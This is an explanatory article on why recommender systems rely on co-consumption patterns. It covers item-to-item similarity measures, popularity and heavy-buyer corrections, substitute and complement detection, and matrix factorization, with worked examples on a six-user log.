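# Why recommender systems rely on co-consumption patterns and not on the content of items

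## What a recommender records and what it is trained to predict

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. An item can be anything in the catalogue, such as a film, song, product, post or video. Recommender systems choose what appears on the YouTube homepage, in Amazon's product suggestions and in the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter).

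There are two basic ways to build a recommender. A *content-based* recommender matches the features of each item (genre, cast, the words of a text), as described by a person or a program, to the features of what the user liked before. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of the Music Genome Project, the database behind the internet radio service Pandora, for which a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. A *collaborative filtering* recommender uses only the record of who consumed what, across many users, and treats two films as similar when the same people watched both. This overlap of audiences is called *co-consumption*. A *hybrid* recommender uses both the record and the descriptions.

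The claim that recommenders rely on co-consumption and not on content is strictly true of collaborative filtering, which does not take content as an input. In *How Today's Recommender Systems Use Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, says these systems "do something totally trivial, but at massive scale," and complains that people imagine them choosing films from intimate knowledge, as a spouse would.

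The claim that recommenders rely on co-consumption patterns and not on content is only partly true of the systems that large platforms run in 2026. Industrial recommenders relied on arbitrary item numbers for most of the past two decades, according to Niu's *From Raw IDs to Semantic Planning* (2026). Engineers now increasingly replace these numbers with *semantic IDs*, short codes computed from an item's content, so that similar items share part of the code. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, lists deployments at Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. YouTube has gone further and launched a recommender that starts from a pre-trained language model, which *PLUM* (2025) describes. Yet YouTube's help page still explains that the system compares a person's viewing habits with similar ones and suggests videos accordingly. Both descriptions can be true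 because these systems use content as one of their inputs but still predict behaviour.

### From Tapestry to the Netflix Prize

The term "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an experimental mail system at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes how people could record their reactions to documents and others could write filters that used those reactions, such as one for every message that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied to. Tapestry could also filter on the words in a document, so it would now be called a hybrid. Its users had to know whose judgement to trust. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) removed that requirement for readers of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and a server correlated the scores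 to find people who had agreed in the past, then used their scores to predict how much each reader would like an article. Amazon compared products instead of people. Its item-to-item method, which had been running for six years when three of its researchers published it in 2003, looks up the products that buyers of a given product are unusually likely to buy as well, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, later made matrix factorization well known. This method infers a short list of numbers for each user and each film from the ratings alone. The winning entries of Koren and colleagues combined more than 100 sets of predictors, most of them factorization models.

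Leaving the content out was deliberate. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that people, unlike computers, have no trouble with synonyms, ambiguous words and context, and can also judge whether a text is any good. In a collaborative filter, the readers therefore judge the articles and the server collects their judgments. Koren and colleagues added that descriptions of items can be hard to get, whereas a method that needs only past behaviour works unchanged for both films and groceries. The drawback was already apparent in 1994, when GroupLens could not make predictions about an article that no one had read, an instance of what the field now calls *cold start*.

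### The interaction log

Collaborative filtering starts with the *interaction log*, a record of which user did what to which item, and when. Some entries are *explicit* ratings, where the user states an opinion, such as stars on Netflix or thumbs up or down on a TiVo television recorder. Far more are *implicit* signals, such as purchases, clicks, searches and watch time, from which engineers infer an opinion. YouTube uses both. Its main signals include watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, the "Not interested" button and surveys that ask people to rate videos they watched. The company puts the total at over 80 billion pieces of information a day.

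Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe the difficulties in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, for which they built a television recommender from viewing records alone. The records did not show what people disliked, because someone who never watched a show may not have known it existed. Implicit signals are also noisy, since a purchase may be a gift and a viewer may be asleep in front of the television. A larger number does not mean a stronger preference either, because someone may watch a favourite film once and a series they merely like every week.

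They addressed this by deriving two values from each observation, a preference and a confidence in that preference. In their data, 0.7 meant that a user had watched 70% of a show, and 2 meant that the user had watched it twice. The preference is 1 if the user watched any of the show and 0 otherwise, and the confidence grows with the amount watched. With the setting that worked well in their experiments, the confidence was 41 for a show that a user had watched once in full and 1 for a show that the user had never watched. Not watching a show therefore counts as very weak evidence that the user isn't interested in it.

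### A log of six people and five videos

We can picture the log as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In the example below, a 1 means the user watched the video.

| | A: bread-baking video | B: pasta video | C: chess lesson | D: hit music video | E: new bread-baking video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| User 3 | 1 | | | 1 | |
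| User 4 | | | 1 | 1 | |
| User 5 | | | 1 | 1 | |
| User 6 | | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The words in the top row are for the reader. A pure collaborative filter has only the letters to identify the items. The table still holds some information about subject matter, because the bread video A and the pasta video B have two viewers in common (users 1 and 2), while A and the chess lesson C have none. Anyone could infer from this that A belongs with B without knowing that either is about food.

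In the table, everybody watched the music video D, so D shares viewers with every other video that has any. This overlap tells us very little about what D resembles. Nobody has watched E, so the log doesn't connect it to A, even though E is closer in subject to A than any other video in the catalogue.

Half of the 30 cells in this table contain a 1, but real tables are far emptier. A person who has watched 1,000 videos from a catalogue of 10 million has filled one in 10,000 of the cells in their row. Amazon Science describes the task for Prime Video, Amazon's film service, as filling in the blanks of such a table with the probability that each customer will watch each film.

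### Item IDs and embeddings

The letters A to E are *item IDs*, which identify items without describing them. Niu lists exact lookup, logging, and memorizing facts about one specific item as uses for such identifiers. If every video in the table were renamed consistently in every row, a pure collaborative filter would recommend the same videos under their new names.

IDs are arbitrary names, so arithmetic on them is useless. Most modern recommenders therefore replace each item's and user's ID with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents that item or user. To estimate how well a user and an item fit, the system takes the *dot product* of their embeddings by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. If user 3 has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the pasta video B has (0.8, 0.2), and the chess lesson C has (0.1, 0.9), then user 3 scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 with B and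 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 with C, so the system would recommend the pasta video. Real embeddings are longer; Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100 numbers for each user and film.

In collaborative filtering, the numbers in an item's embedding come from the log. Training adjusts them until the dot products fit the recorded behaviour, and nobody decides beforehand what each position in the list, called a *latent factor*, should mean. In a content-based system, a program computes the numbers from the item's text, sound or images. The two kinds of embedding look the same from outside, so someone who learns that a platform "compares embeddings" still can't tell whether any part of the system has processed the item itself.

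### Retrieval and ranking

Large platforms usually choose recommendations in two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one model that generates candidates and a second that ranks them. The first stage, *retrieval*, cuts YouTube's catalogue from millions of videos to hundreds that may suit the user, according to lecture slides on the system by del Río (2016). The second stage, *ranking*, puts those in order. Splitting the work reduces computation, because a quick comparison can cover the whole catalogue and a slower, more thorough model then has to process only the videos that are left.

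X's For You feed follows the same plan, according to its published code (X, 2026). One network turns a user's features and history into an embedding, and another turns each post into an embedding. The system retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. A larger model then scores these posts, together with recent posts from accounts the user follows.

Retrieval comes before ranking, so if it depends on embeddings that come only from behaviour, a new bread-baking video like E may never get into the few hundred candidates that the ranking model scores, however accurately the model could have scored it.

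### The training target

Engineers train these models to predict what a user will do. For retrieval at YouTube, del Río gives the target as a classification problem: given a user and a context, which one of millions of videos does the user watch? With *u* for the embedding of the user in that context and *v*ᵢ for the embedding of video *i*, the model's answer is

P(user watches *i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ · *u*),

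where the sum runs over all videos in the catalogue. The formula turns dot products into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then compares the probabilities with what happened. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the video the person really watched. Say user 3, who has watched A and D, goes on to watch B. A model that gave B a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30. Training nudges the numbers in whatever direction makes the penalty smaller, over a very large number of such events.

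The company decides which actions its recommender predicts. YouTube's 2016 ranking model predicted expected watch time, according to a blog summary of the paper *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). X's ranking model estimates the probabilities of 15 actions, including liking, replying, lingering on a post and blocking its author. The post's final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

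What a recommender is trained to predict can matter more than which model it uses. In 2014 a team at Amazon was building a new recommender for Prime Video with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. The team first trained it to fill in the customer-by-film grid. It did worse than both the item-to-item method and a plain list of the fortnight's most popular rentals, and the researchers reran the experiments several times to look for a mistake. They then sorted the viewing data by date, trained the network on what customers had watched before a cutoff, and tested it on the two weeks after. A recommendation list succeeded if the customer watched at least one of its top six films in that period. On this measure, Amazon Science reports, the autoencoder beat the item-to-item method two to one. The explanation was that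 most people on a given evening prefer a recent release to a neglected classic in their favourite genre. A complete picture of someone's taste was therefore a poor guide to what they would watch next, which was what Amazon needed to predict.

The same reasoning applies to understanding an item. Two models that assign the same probabilities incur the same penalty for user 3, even if one represents what happens in each video in detail and the other represents only who watched what. Training therefore favours representing content only as far as it improves the prediction. The improvement may be small or nil for video B, which already has viewers in the log, but it could be large for E, which has none. If user 1 watches E next, a model with access to the titles could have linked it to A, while a model with only the log would have had no information to rank it above any other unwatched video.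 How strongly training favours representing content depends partly on how many recorded events involve items like E.

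## Computing similarity from shared audiences

Amazon's item-to-item method uses no trained model. A program counts the people who consumed both items in a pair, adjusts the count for the items' popularity, and recommends the items that score highest with those a user has already consumed. Engineers still use the approach widely. Jiang (2026), in *Efficient Swing Computation for Retrieval in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, ranks it among the most popular retrieval methods.

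### From the log to a recommendation

*Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes the procedure as a set of nested loops that takes one item at a time. For the bread video A in the example log, the program finds the audience (users 1, 2 and 3) and tallies everything else they watched, which gives 2 for the pasta video B and 3 for the hit music video D. It never compares A with the chess lesson C, because no viewer of A watched C. In a large store many pairs of products have no customer in common, so skipping them saves a lot of computation.

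A count of 2 means little by itself. Two shared viewers are a lot for a pair of videos with three viewers each and almost nothing for a pair with a million each. The program therefore normalizes the count, and a common way to do that is the *cosine*. Each item becomes a column of ones and zeros, with one entry per user, and the cosine of the angle between two columns measures how closely they agree. For yes/no data the formula comes down to

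cosine(*i*, *j*) = |*U*ᵢ ∩ *U*ⱼ| / √(|*U*ᵢ| × |*U*ⱼ|),

where *U*ᵢ is the set of users who consumed item *i* and the bars count the members of a set. Two items with identical audiences score 1, and two items with no user in common score 0. A and B have two viewers in common and three viewers each, so they score 2/√9 = 0.67. B and C have only user 6 in common and score 1/√9 = 0.33.

The program then stores a short list of the highest-scoring neighbours for each item. Deshpande and Karypis (2004), in *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, found that 10 to 30 neighbours per item gave good results and that longer lists brought little or no improvement.

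To make a recommendation, the program looks up the neighbours of each item the user has consumed, adds up each neighbour's similarities to those items, and drops anything the user has already seen. User 3 has watched A and D. The pasta video B scores 0.667 with A and 0.707 with D, for a total of 1.374. The chess lesson C scores 0 with A and 0.707 with D, for a total of 0.707. The program therefore recommends the pasta video. Deshpande and Karypis also rescale each item's list of similarities to add up to 1, which always improved the recommendations in their tests. Without rescaling, items with few buyers can have unusually high similarities to each other and dominate the sum.

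Where users give star ratings, the same neighbours can also be used to predict a rating. In *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001) averaged the user's own ratings of neighbouring items, weighted by similarity. If someone gave 5 stars to a film with a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 2 stars to a film with a similarity of 0.4, the prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) / 1.2 = 4 stars. They also tried subtracting each user's average from their ratings before computing similarities, because a harsh critic's 3 may mean the same as someone else's 5.

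Amazon chose this design largely for speed. Searching for similar people, as GroupLens did, gets slower as the number of customers grows, and Amazon had more than 29 million customers in 2003. By comparing items instead, the company could do the slow counting in advance and only look up a few lists when a customer visited the site. According to Linden and colleagues, two or three purchases were enough for good recommendations. Deshpande and Karypis compared the two approaches on eight real datasets and found the item-based one up to 100 times faster, with recommendations of similar or better quality.

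### Why a hit resembles everything

Cosine similarity can still favour popular items, as the example log shows. A, a bread-baking video, has three viewers, all of whom also watched D, a hit music video with six viewers. A and D therefore score 3/√18 = 0.71, while A and B score 0.67. This makes D the closest neighbour of A and the first recommendation for someone who had watched only A. Raw counts favour popular items even more. According to Amazon Science, if Amazon had simply counted joint purchases, a few bestsellers such as Harry Potter books and trash bags would have topped the recommendations for every customer.

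A natural correction is to divide the number of viewers two videos share by the number they would share if watching one had nothing to do with watching the other. With *n* users in the log, the expected number is |*U*ᵢ| × |*U*ⱼ| / *n*. For A and D, it is 3 × 6 / 6 = 3, and they share 3 viewers, so the ratio is 1.00. For A and B, it is 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5, and they share 2 viewers, so the ratio is 1.33 and the pasta video now comes first. B and C have a ratio of 0.67, so they share fewer viewers than expected by chance.

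The cosine lets the hit through because it divides by only the square root of the hit's audience. Deshpande and Karypis make the strength of the correction adjustable:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = |*U*ᵢ ∩ *U*ⱼ| / (|*U*ᵢ| × |*U*ⱼ|^α),

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the formula gives the share of *i*'s audience that also consumed *j*, which is 100% for the hit and 67% for the pasta video. With α = 1 it ranks the neighbours of A in the same order as the ratio to chance. The cosine ranks them in the same order as α = 0.5, and B overtakes D only when α passes about 0.585.

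The example exaggerates the problem for obscure items. Two unrelated items have an expected cosine of about √(*p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of all users who consumed item *i*. Half of the users watched A and all of them watched D, which gives √0.5 = 0.71, the same score as in the example. In a real catalogue, a video watched by 0.01% of users and a hit watched by 10% would score only 0.003 by chance, so any genuinely similar item would easily score higher than the hit. Two unrelated hits that each reached 30% of users would still score 0.3. Deshpande and Karypis note that, under the cosine, popular items therefore mostly resemble other popular items.

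Fully correcting for chance overrates videos with very few viewers. Suppose the log also had a video F that only user 1 had watched. A and F would have one viewer in common against an expected 0.5, a ratio of 2.0, so F would rank above the pasta video because of a single viewer. In this small log, B ranks above both D and F only if α is between about 0.59 and 0.63. Deshpande and Karypis found that the best value of α differed between datasets and that the choice of value greatly affected the results. No value is right in general, because a coincidence can't be told apart from a small but real connection until more people have watched the videos.

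### Correcting for heavy buyers

Amazon originally treated products A and B as related if buyers of A were more likely than the average customer to buy B. The company took years to find the mistake in this measure. People who buy a lot are more likely to have bought any given product, so A's buyers tend to be heavy buyers, who are also more likely to have bought B. This made unrelated products look related. Brent Smith, one of the method's inventors, told Amazon Science that correcting the mathematics brought a large improvement.

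Smith and Linden gave the corrected formula in *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com* (2017). It estimates how many buyers of A would also have bought B by chance, given how much each of them bought:

*E* = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*],

where the sum runs over the buyers of A, *m* is the number of other purchases each one made, and *p* is the share of all purchases in the store that were of B. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of *m* random purchases is a B. If one purchase in 1,000 is a pair of garden gloves, a customer with 10 other purchases has a 1% chance of having bought gloves, and a customer with 500 has a 39% chance. A hundred buyers of the second sort would include about 39 glove owners even if gloves had nothing to do with A.

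The next step is to compare the actual number of shared buyers, *N*, with *E*. Smith and Linden warn that the plain difference *N* − *E* favours bestsellers, while dividing the difference by *E* makes it too easy for slow sellers to score highly. They suggest dividing by √*E* as a compromise. In the example log, B accounts for 3 of the 15 viewings and D for 6, so *E* is 0.92 for A with B and 1.68 for A with D. The plain difference favours the hit, D (1.32 against 1.08), while dividing by √*E* puts the pasta video, B, back ahead (1.13 against 1.02).

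Other researchers reduce the influence of heavy buyers directly. Deshpande and Karypis weight each customer by one over the square root of the number of things that customer bought, so a person with 7 purchases counts 0.38 towards a pair and a person with 52 counts 0.14. They reason that people who buy little tend to stick to a few kinds of product. Jiang says that Alibaba, Kuaishou and the shopping platform Shopee use *Swing*, a measure based on pairs of users. Each pair of users who both consumed items *i* and *j* adds 1/(1 + *s*) to the similarity of *i* and *j*, where *s* is the number of items the pair has in common overall. Two people whose histories overlap only in these two products are better evidence that the products are related than two people who have hundreds of purchases in common.

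| Measure | A and B (pasta) | A and D (hit) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared viewers | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Actual overlap divided by expected overlap | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Smith and Linden's score | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Swing | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Swing does badly here because it corrects for active users but not for popular items, and because adding a third shared viewer to two triples the number of pairs. It is also slow because there are so many pairs: an item with 100,000 buyers has about 5 billion. Some implementations consider at most 600 users per item, but Jiang found that this lowers the quality of the results. Jiang's solution estimates the scores from random samples of pairs. On the largest dataset tested, it found an item's 100 closest neighbours with more than 99.9% precision in 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for the exact calculation.

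None of these measures can link the new bread-baking video E to A, because E has no viewers yet. The cosine similarity, for example, would be zero divided by zero. Even a first viewer might not help. If that viewer were user 4, a chess fan, E would score 0.58 with the chess lesson and 0 with A.

### What a shared audience mixes together

The similarity score depends on how many people consumed both items, but it doesn't record why they did. The items may cover the same subject, as A and B do, or be two seasons of one series. One may be an accessory to the other, like a case for a phone, or an alternative to it, like a second flavour of dog food bought after the dog refused the first. A parent and a child may share an account, which connects a crime drama with a cartoon. The shop may also have caused the overlap by displaying the two products side by side or by offering free delivery on larger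 orders.

Counts of shared buyers include both related and unrelated products. In *Beyond Co-purchase Relation*, Osowska-Kurczab, Nazarko and colleagues (2026) at the online marketplace Allegro had annotators label 400 pairs of products that the same customers had bought within a limited period. The annotators labelled 29% of the pairs as *complements*, which people buy in addition to each other, 28% as *substitutes*, which people buy instead of each other, and 44% as unrelated.

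When Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues kept only the pairs that many customers had bought, the share of unrelated pairs fell to 22%, but substitutes rose to 43% and complements only to 36%. Products from a single shopping cart were often nearly identical, while counting purchases over a very long period brought in unrelated products. Allegro also encourages customers to order several things from one seller, so some pairs reflect delivery arrangements more than how the products are used.

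Information about the products helped most. The team kept only pairs from the same department but different categories, such as a tripod and a camera lens. In the set they filtered this way, the share of complements rose from 36% to 61% and the share of substitutes fell from 16% to 4%, but 35% of the pairs were still unrelated. *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation* (2025) attributes such noise mainly to popular products, which turn up in everyone's purchases, and to irregular buying habits.

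For a film service this mixture may do little harm, since someone who liked one thriller may well want another. It matters more for a shop, because a customer who is choosing a phone wants to see other phones, while one who has just bought a phone wants a case or a charger. Cosine similarity also ignores the direction of the relation, since it gives a pair of items the same score both ways. According to Communications of the ACM, a shop should suggest a case to someone who buys a phone, but not a phone to someone who buys a case.

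### Separating substitutes from complements

Behaviour logs can help distinguish substitutes from complements if they record views and purchases separately. People compare several phones and buy one, so products that the same people viewed are likely to be substitutes, and products that the same people bought are more likely to be complements. Purchases alone can also help identify both relations. In *Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data*, a collaboration between the University of Oxford and the supermarket chain Tesco, Tian, Lautz and colleagues (2021) looked for them by comparing sales records with what chance would produce. They checked the results against the shop's product categories and a large collection of recipes.

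*Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* (McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec, 2015) describes Sceptre, a system that predicts links between products mainly from the text of reviews, with some help from categories, prices, brands and ratings. The data covered about 9 million Amazon products, including 144 million reviews and 237 million links that Amazon displayed between products. The paper treats "users who viewed x also viewed y" as a sign of substitutes and "users who bought x also bought y" as a sign of complements.

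Sceptre represents each product by a list of *topics*, groups of words that tend to occur together in reviews. One topic for electronics, for example, contained "Otterbox", "Defender" and "bulky", and the researchers labelled it "heavy-duty cases". For each pair of products the system makes two estimates and multiplies them:

P(link from *i* to *j*) = P(*i* and *j* are related) × P(the link runs from *i* to *j*, given that they are related).

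Sceptre uses the topics two products share to estimate whether they are related, and the differences between their topics to estimate which one to recommend to buyers of the other. For example, a laptop and a replacement battery can be related, but it makes sense to suggest only the battery to someone who has bought the laptop, not the laptop to someone who has bought the battery. Sceptre learns the topics and the prediction rules together, so the topics are useful for predicting links. McAuley and colleagues also used known substitutes as examples of products that are not complements, and known complements as examples of products that are not substitutes. Without these examples, a system could do quite well by learning only that two products are somehow related.

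On pairs that it had not seen in training, Sceptre was right for 94.8% of the substitute tests and 90.2% of the complement tests, averaged over product categories. Guessing at random would have got between 50% and 70%, depending on the category. A simpler method that predicted links from Amazon's product categories alone did respectably on substitutes and poorly on complements:

| | Substitutes: categories only | Substitutes: Sceptre | Complements: categories only | Complements: Sceptre |
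|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 78.7% | 96.7% | 61.1% | 94.1% |
| Electronics | 87.3% | 95.7% | 60.2% | 88.8% |
| Books | 87.8% | 93.8% | 66.3% | 89.9% |

This makes sense because one pair of jeans can replace another and both are in the same category, whereas items that go with jeans can be in many categories. McAuley and colleagues also ran an ordinary item-to-item filter and found Sceptre about ten times as precise at identifying related clothing. But the comparison was biased toward Sceptre because the researchers had no purchase records. Their filter had to count people who had *reviewed* both products, and far fewer people write reviews than buy things.

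A larger problem with the accuracy figures is that the correct answers came from behaviour. A score of 90% on complements means that Sceptre usually predicted whether Amazon would display an "also bought" link. If Amazon's links were anything like Allegro's pairs, many of them connected products that don't go together. A small study provides better evidence. People compared Sceptre's suggestions with Amazon's for 200 items of clothing, without knowing which were which. They preferred Amazon's "also viewed" lists as substitutes but overwhelmingly preferred Sceptre's complements. So browsing records were already good at finding alternatives, while the text and the training against substitutes improved on purchase records where those records were weakest.

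More recent systems still start with shared audiences but use product information to refine the results. *Large Scale Product Graph Construction for Recommendation in E-commerce* (2020) uses Swing to find substitutes, but for complements it adds product categories and the order in which people bought things. *Multi-modal Relational Item Representation Learning for Inferring Substitutable and Complementary Items* (2025) uses a language model to filter a sample of pairs from the log, then trains a cheaper model on the pairs that pass, because running the language model on every pair would cost too much. Allegro trains its system for complements on filtered purchases, but represents each product by its title, price and category, and suggests only products from compatible categories. It runs this system alongside ordinary collaborative filtering.

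Categories also can't fully determine which products go together. Phones and phone cases are complementary categories, but an Android case won't fit an iPhone. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026), a report on a shared test for product search researchers, gives this example and adds that no good datasets yet exist for training or testing models on such fine distinctions. Allegro relies partly on rules that need no purchase records, because its business experts write them from detailed product specifications.

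## Learning hidden factors from the interaction table

Counting shared audiences gives a score of 0 to any two items that nobody consumed together, even if they are indirectly connected. Two obscure bread videos, for example, may have no viewer in common even though each one's viewers also watch pasta videos. *Matrix factorization* can pick up such connections because it uses the whole table at once to fit an embedding to each user and each item. Koren and colleagues found it more accurate than neighbour methods on the Netflix Prize data, in which about 500,000 customers had given 100 million ratings to 17,000 films. Those ratings fill little more than 1% of the table. A model with 50 factors fits about 26 million numbers to the 100 million ratings, so it has to rely on patterns that many customers share.

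### Predicting a rating

Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with a taste for particular kinds of film. Some people rate harshly, and some films get high ratings from almost everyone. The model therefore predicts user *u*'s rating of item *i* as the sum of four terms:

*r̂*ᵤᵢ = μ + *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵢ is the item's *bias* (how far its ratings tend to be above or below the average), *b*ᵤ is the user's bias, and the last term is the dot product of the item's embedding *q*ᵢ and the user's embedding *p*ᵤ. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, the film *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe, a critical user, tends to give 0.3 less, so the first three terms add up to 3.9. The dot product adjusts this for the match between Joe and *Titanic*. If it were −0.6, the prediction would be 3.3.

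Simon Funk, whose 2006 blog post popularized the method among Netflix Prize contestants, explained the dot product in *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007). One of a film's numbers might represent how much action it has, and the user's corresponding number how much they like action. This is an interpretation, since nobody specifies that these numbers should measure action.

### Fitting the numbers

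Training looks for the biases and embeddings that minimize

Σ [(*r*ᵤᵢ − *r̂*ᵤᵢ)² + λ(‖*p*ᵤ‖² + ‖*q*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵤ² + *b*ᵢ²)],

where *r*ᵤᵢ is the actual rating, ‖*p*ᵤ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *p*ᵤ, and the outer sum runs over the known ratings only. The first part penalizes errors. The second part, called *regularization*, penalizes large numbers. Without it, a customer who had rated three films could end up with 50 numbers that reproduced those three ratings perfectly and predicted the fourth badly. Engineers usually choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by testing the model on ratings that they held back from training.

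A common way to minimize this loss is *stochastic gradient descent*, which goes through the known ratings one at a time and slightly corrects the numbers after each. Leaving out the biases, the error is *e* = *r*ᵤᵢ − *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ, and the corrections are

*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ + γ(*e p*ᵤ − λ*q*ᵢ)

*p*ᵤ ← *p*ᵤ + γ(*e q*ᵢ − λ*p*ᵤ),

where γ is the step size. Say a user has the embedding (1, 0), an item has (0.5, 0.5), the target is 1, the step size is 0.1 and there is no regularization. The prediction is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The item's embedding changes by 0.1 × 0.5 times the user's embedding and becomes (0.55, 0.5). The user's embedding changes by 0.1 × 0.5 times the item's old embedding and becomes (1.025, 0.025). The new prediction is 1.025 × 0.55 + 0.025 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

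The step moved the user and the item towards each other. If the prediction had been too high, the step would have moved them apart. Over millions of steps, two films liked by the same users move in the same directions and end up with similar embeddings.

Koren and colleagues also tried versions in which users' tastes and the biases of both users and films could change over time. These were their most accurate individual models. The researchers kept each film's embedding fixed, reasoning that items, unlike people, are static. This treats the embedding as a property of the film, although training computes it entirely from what people did.

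### A factor from six viewers

The example log is small enough to factorize exactly. Suppose we treat its blanks as zeros, use each video's average as its bias (0.5 for A, B and C, 1 for D and 0 for E), and leave out user biases and regularization. The single factor that best fits what remains is:

| | A: bread-baking video | B: pasta video | C: chess lesson | D: hit music video | E: new bread-baking video |
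|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.66 | 0 | 0 |

Users 1 and 2 get 0.84 on this factor, user 3 gets 0.47, user 6 gets −0.47, and users 4 and 5 get −0.84. The predictions for user 3 are 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.37 = 0.67 for the pasta video and 0.5 − 0.47 × 0.66 = 0.19 for the chess lesson.

The calculation produced this factor without using the titles, though anyone who saw them would call it cooking versus chess. The factor reflects that A and C had separate groups of viewers and that B had more viewers from A's group than from C's. The hit music video gets 0 because everyone watched it, so its bias already explains its whole column. E, the new bread video, gets 0 because nobody watched it, which places it halfway between baking and chess, just like the music video.

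### Why factors resemble genres

Factors like this also appear in large datasets, because people keep returning to similar things. *Mood Classification Using Listening Data* (Korzeniowski, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) found that 65% of a listener's plays had that listener's most common mood, such as "energetic" or "reflective". If horror fans mostly watch horror, a factor with high values for horror films and horror fans improves many predictions at once, so training is likely to find one.

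Koren and colleagues plotted films by the first two factors learned from the Netflix data. One end of the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, and the other had serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second factor ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones such as *Armageddon*.

Tests against independent labels are better evidence than a plot of familiar films, in which it is easy to see patterns. In *Item2Vec*, Barkan and Koenigstein (2016) factorized a table of how often the same people played each pair of artists on Microsoft's Xbox Music. They checked whether each artist's genre matched the most common genre among its eight nearest neighbours. It did for 85% of the 2,500 most popular artists, but for only 58% of artists with fewer than 15 listeners. A second method, adapted from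 word embeddings, reached 86% and 68%. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the genre catalogue, which listed the rapper DMX under R&B.

Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, used a *sparse autoencoder* to look for individual concepts in matrix factorization embeddings of films from the MovieLens dataset. This network re-expresses each embedding using units, only a few of which are active at a time. The 50 films that most activated one unit were all comedies. The same was true of a second unit for horror and a third for science fiction. Neither the recommender nor the autoencoder had access to genre labels, which the researchers used only to check the results. Other units matched their labels less well, such as the "crime" unit, for which only about half of the top 50 films were crime films. *From Knots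 to Knobs* (2026) reports that units also tend to correspond to single concepts when the recommender is itself an autoencoder.

Korzeniowski and colleagues provide the most striking evidence. They factorized 28 million play counts, then trained a classifier to predict from each song's embedding which of 188 moods the music experts at AllMusic had assigned to it. These embeddings predicted mood better than embeddings computed from the sound, which did better on only 20 of the moods. The comparison may overstate the advantage of the listening data. AllMusic assigns moods to whole albums, and the researchers split the songs at random, so songs from one album could be in both the training and the test set. People who play one song from an album often play others, which would make those songs easy to match. The audio models also date from 2020, and newer ones might do better. Still, the result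 suggests that embeddings learned from behaviour alone can contain a lot of information about content, sometimes more than a program has extracted from the content itself.

### What the factors leave out

All this information reaches the model through viewers' ratings. A film's content affects who watches it and how they rate it, and those ratings determine its embedding. If someone swapped the files of a horror film and a musical but left the log unchanged, retraining on that log would give each title the same embedding as before.

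Anything else that divides audiences can produce a factor. Arviv and colleagues found units for popularity and for films from particular decades. Koren and colleagues described one end of their first factor partly by its audience, as films aimed at men or adolescents. That may be the better description, since a slasher film and a stoner comedy have little in common except who watches them. *Annie Hall* is next to *Citizen Kane* on the first two factors, and only the third separates them. They are very different in style, but both are admired classics by famous directors.

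Tastes also don't have to follow genres. The taste groups listed in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) include horror fans, but also fans of the Coen brothers and of courtroom dramas, for which the list gives no genre. In *GenZ*, Jojic and Jojic (2025) used a language model to find descriptions that predict film embeddings derived from Netflix data. Whether a film belonged to a franchise helped predict its embedding, although this reveals little about what happens in the film.

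The factors don't capture a property that doesn't divide audiences, however obvious it is to a viewer. Even a property that does divide them may not get its own factor. In the matrix factorization model of Arviv and colleagues, nine of the top ten films for the "children's" unit were children's films, but only four of the top ten for the "animation" unit were animated. One possible reason is that the same families watch both animated and live-action children's films. But a neural recommender trained on the same ratings had an animation unit whose top ten films were all animated, so the ratings did contain the distinction.

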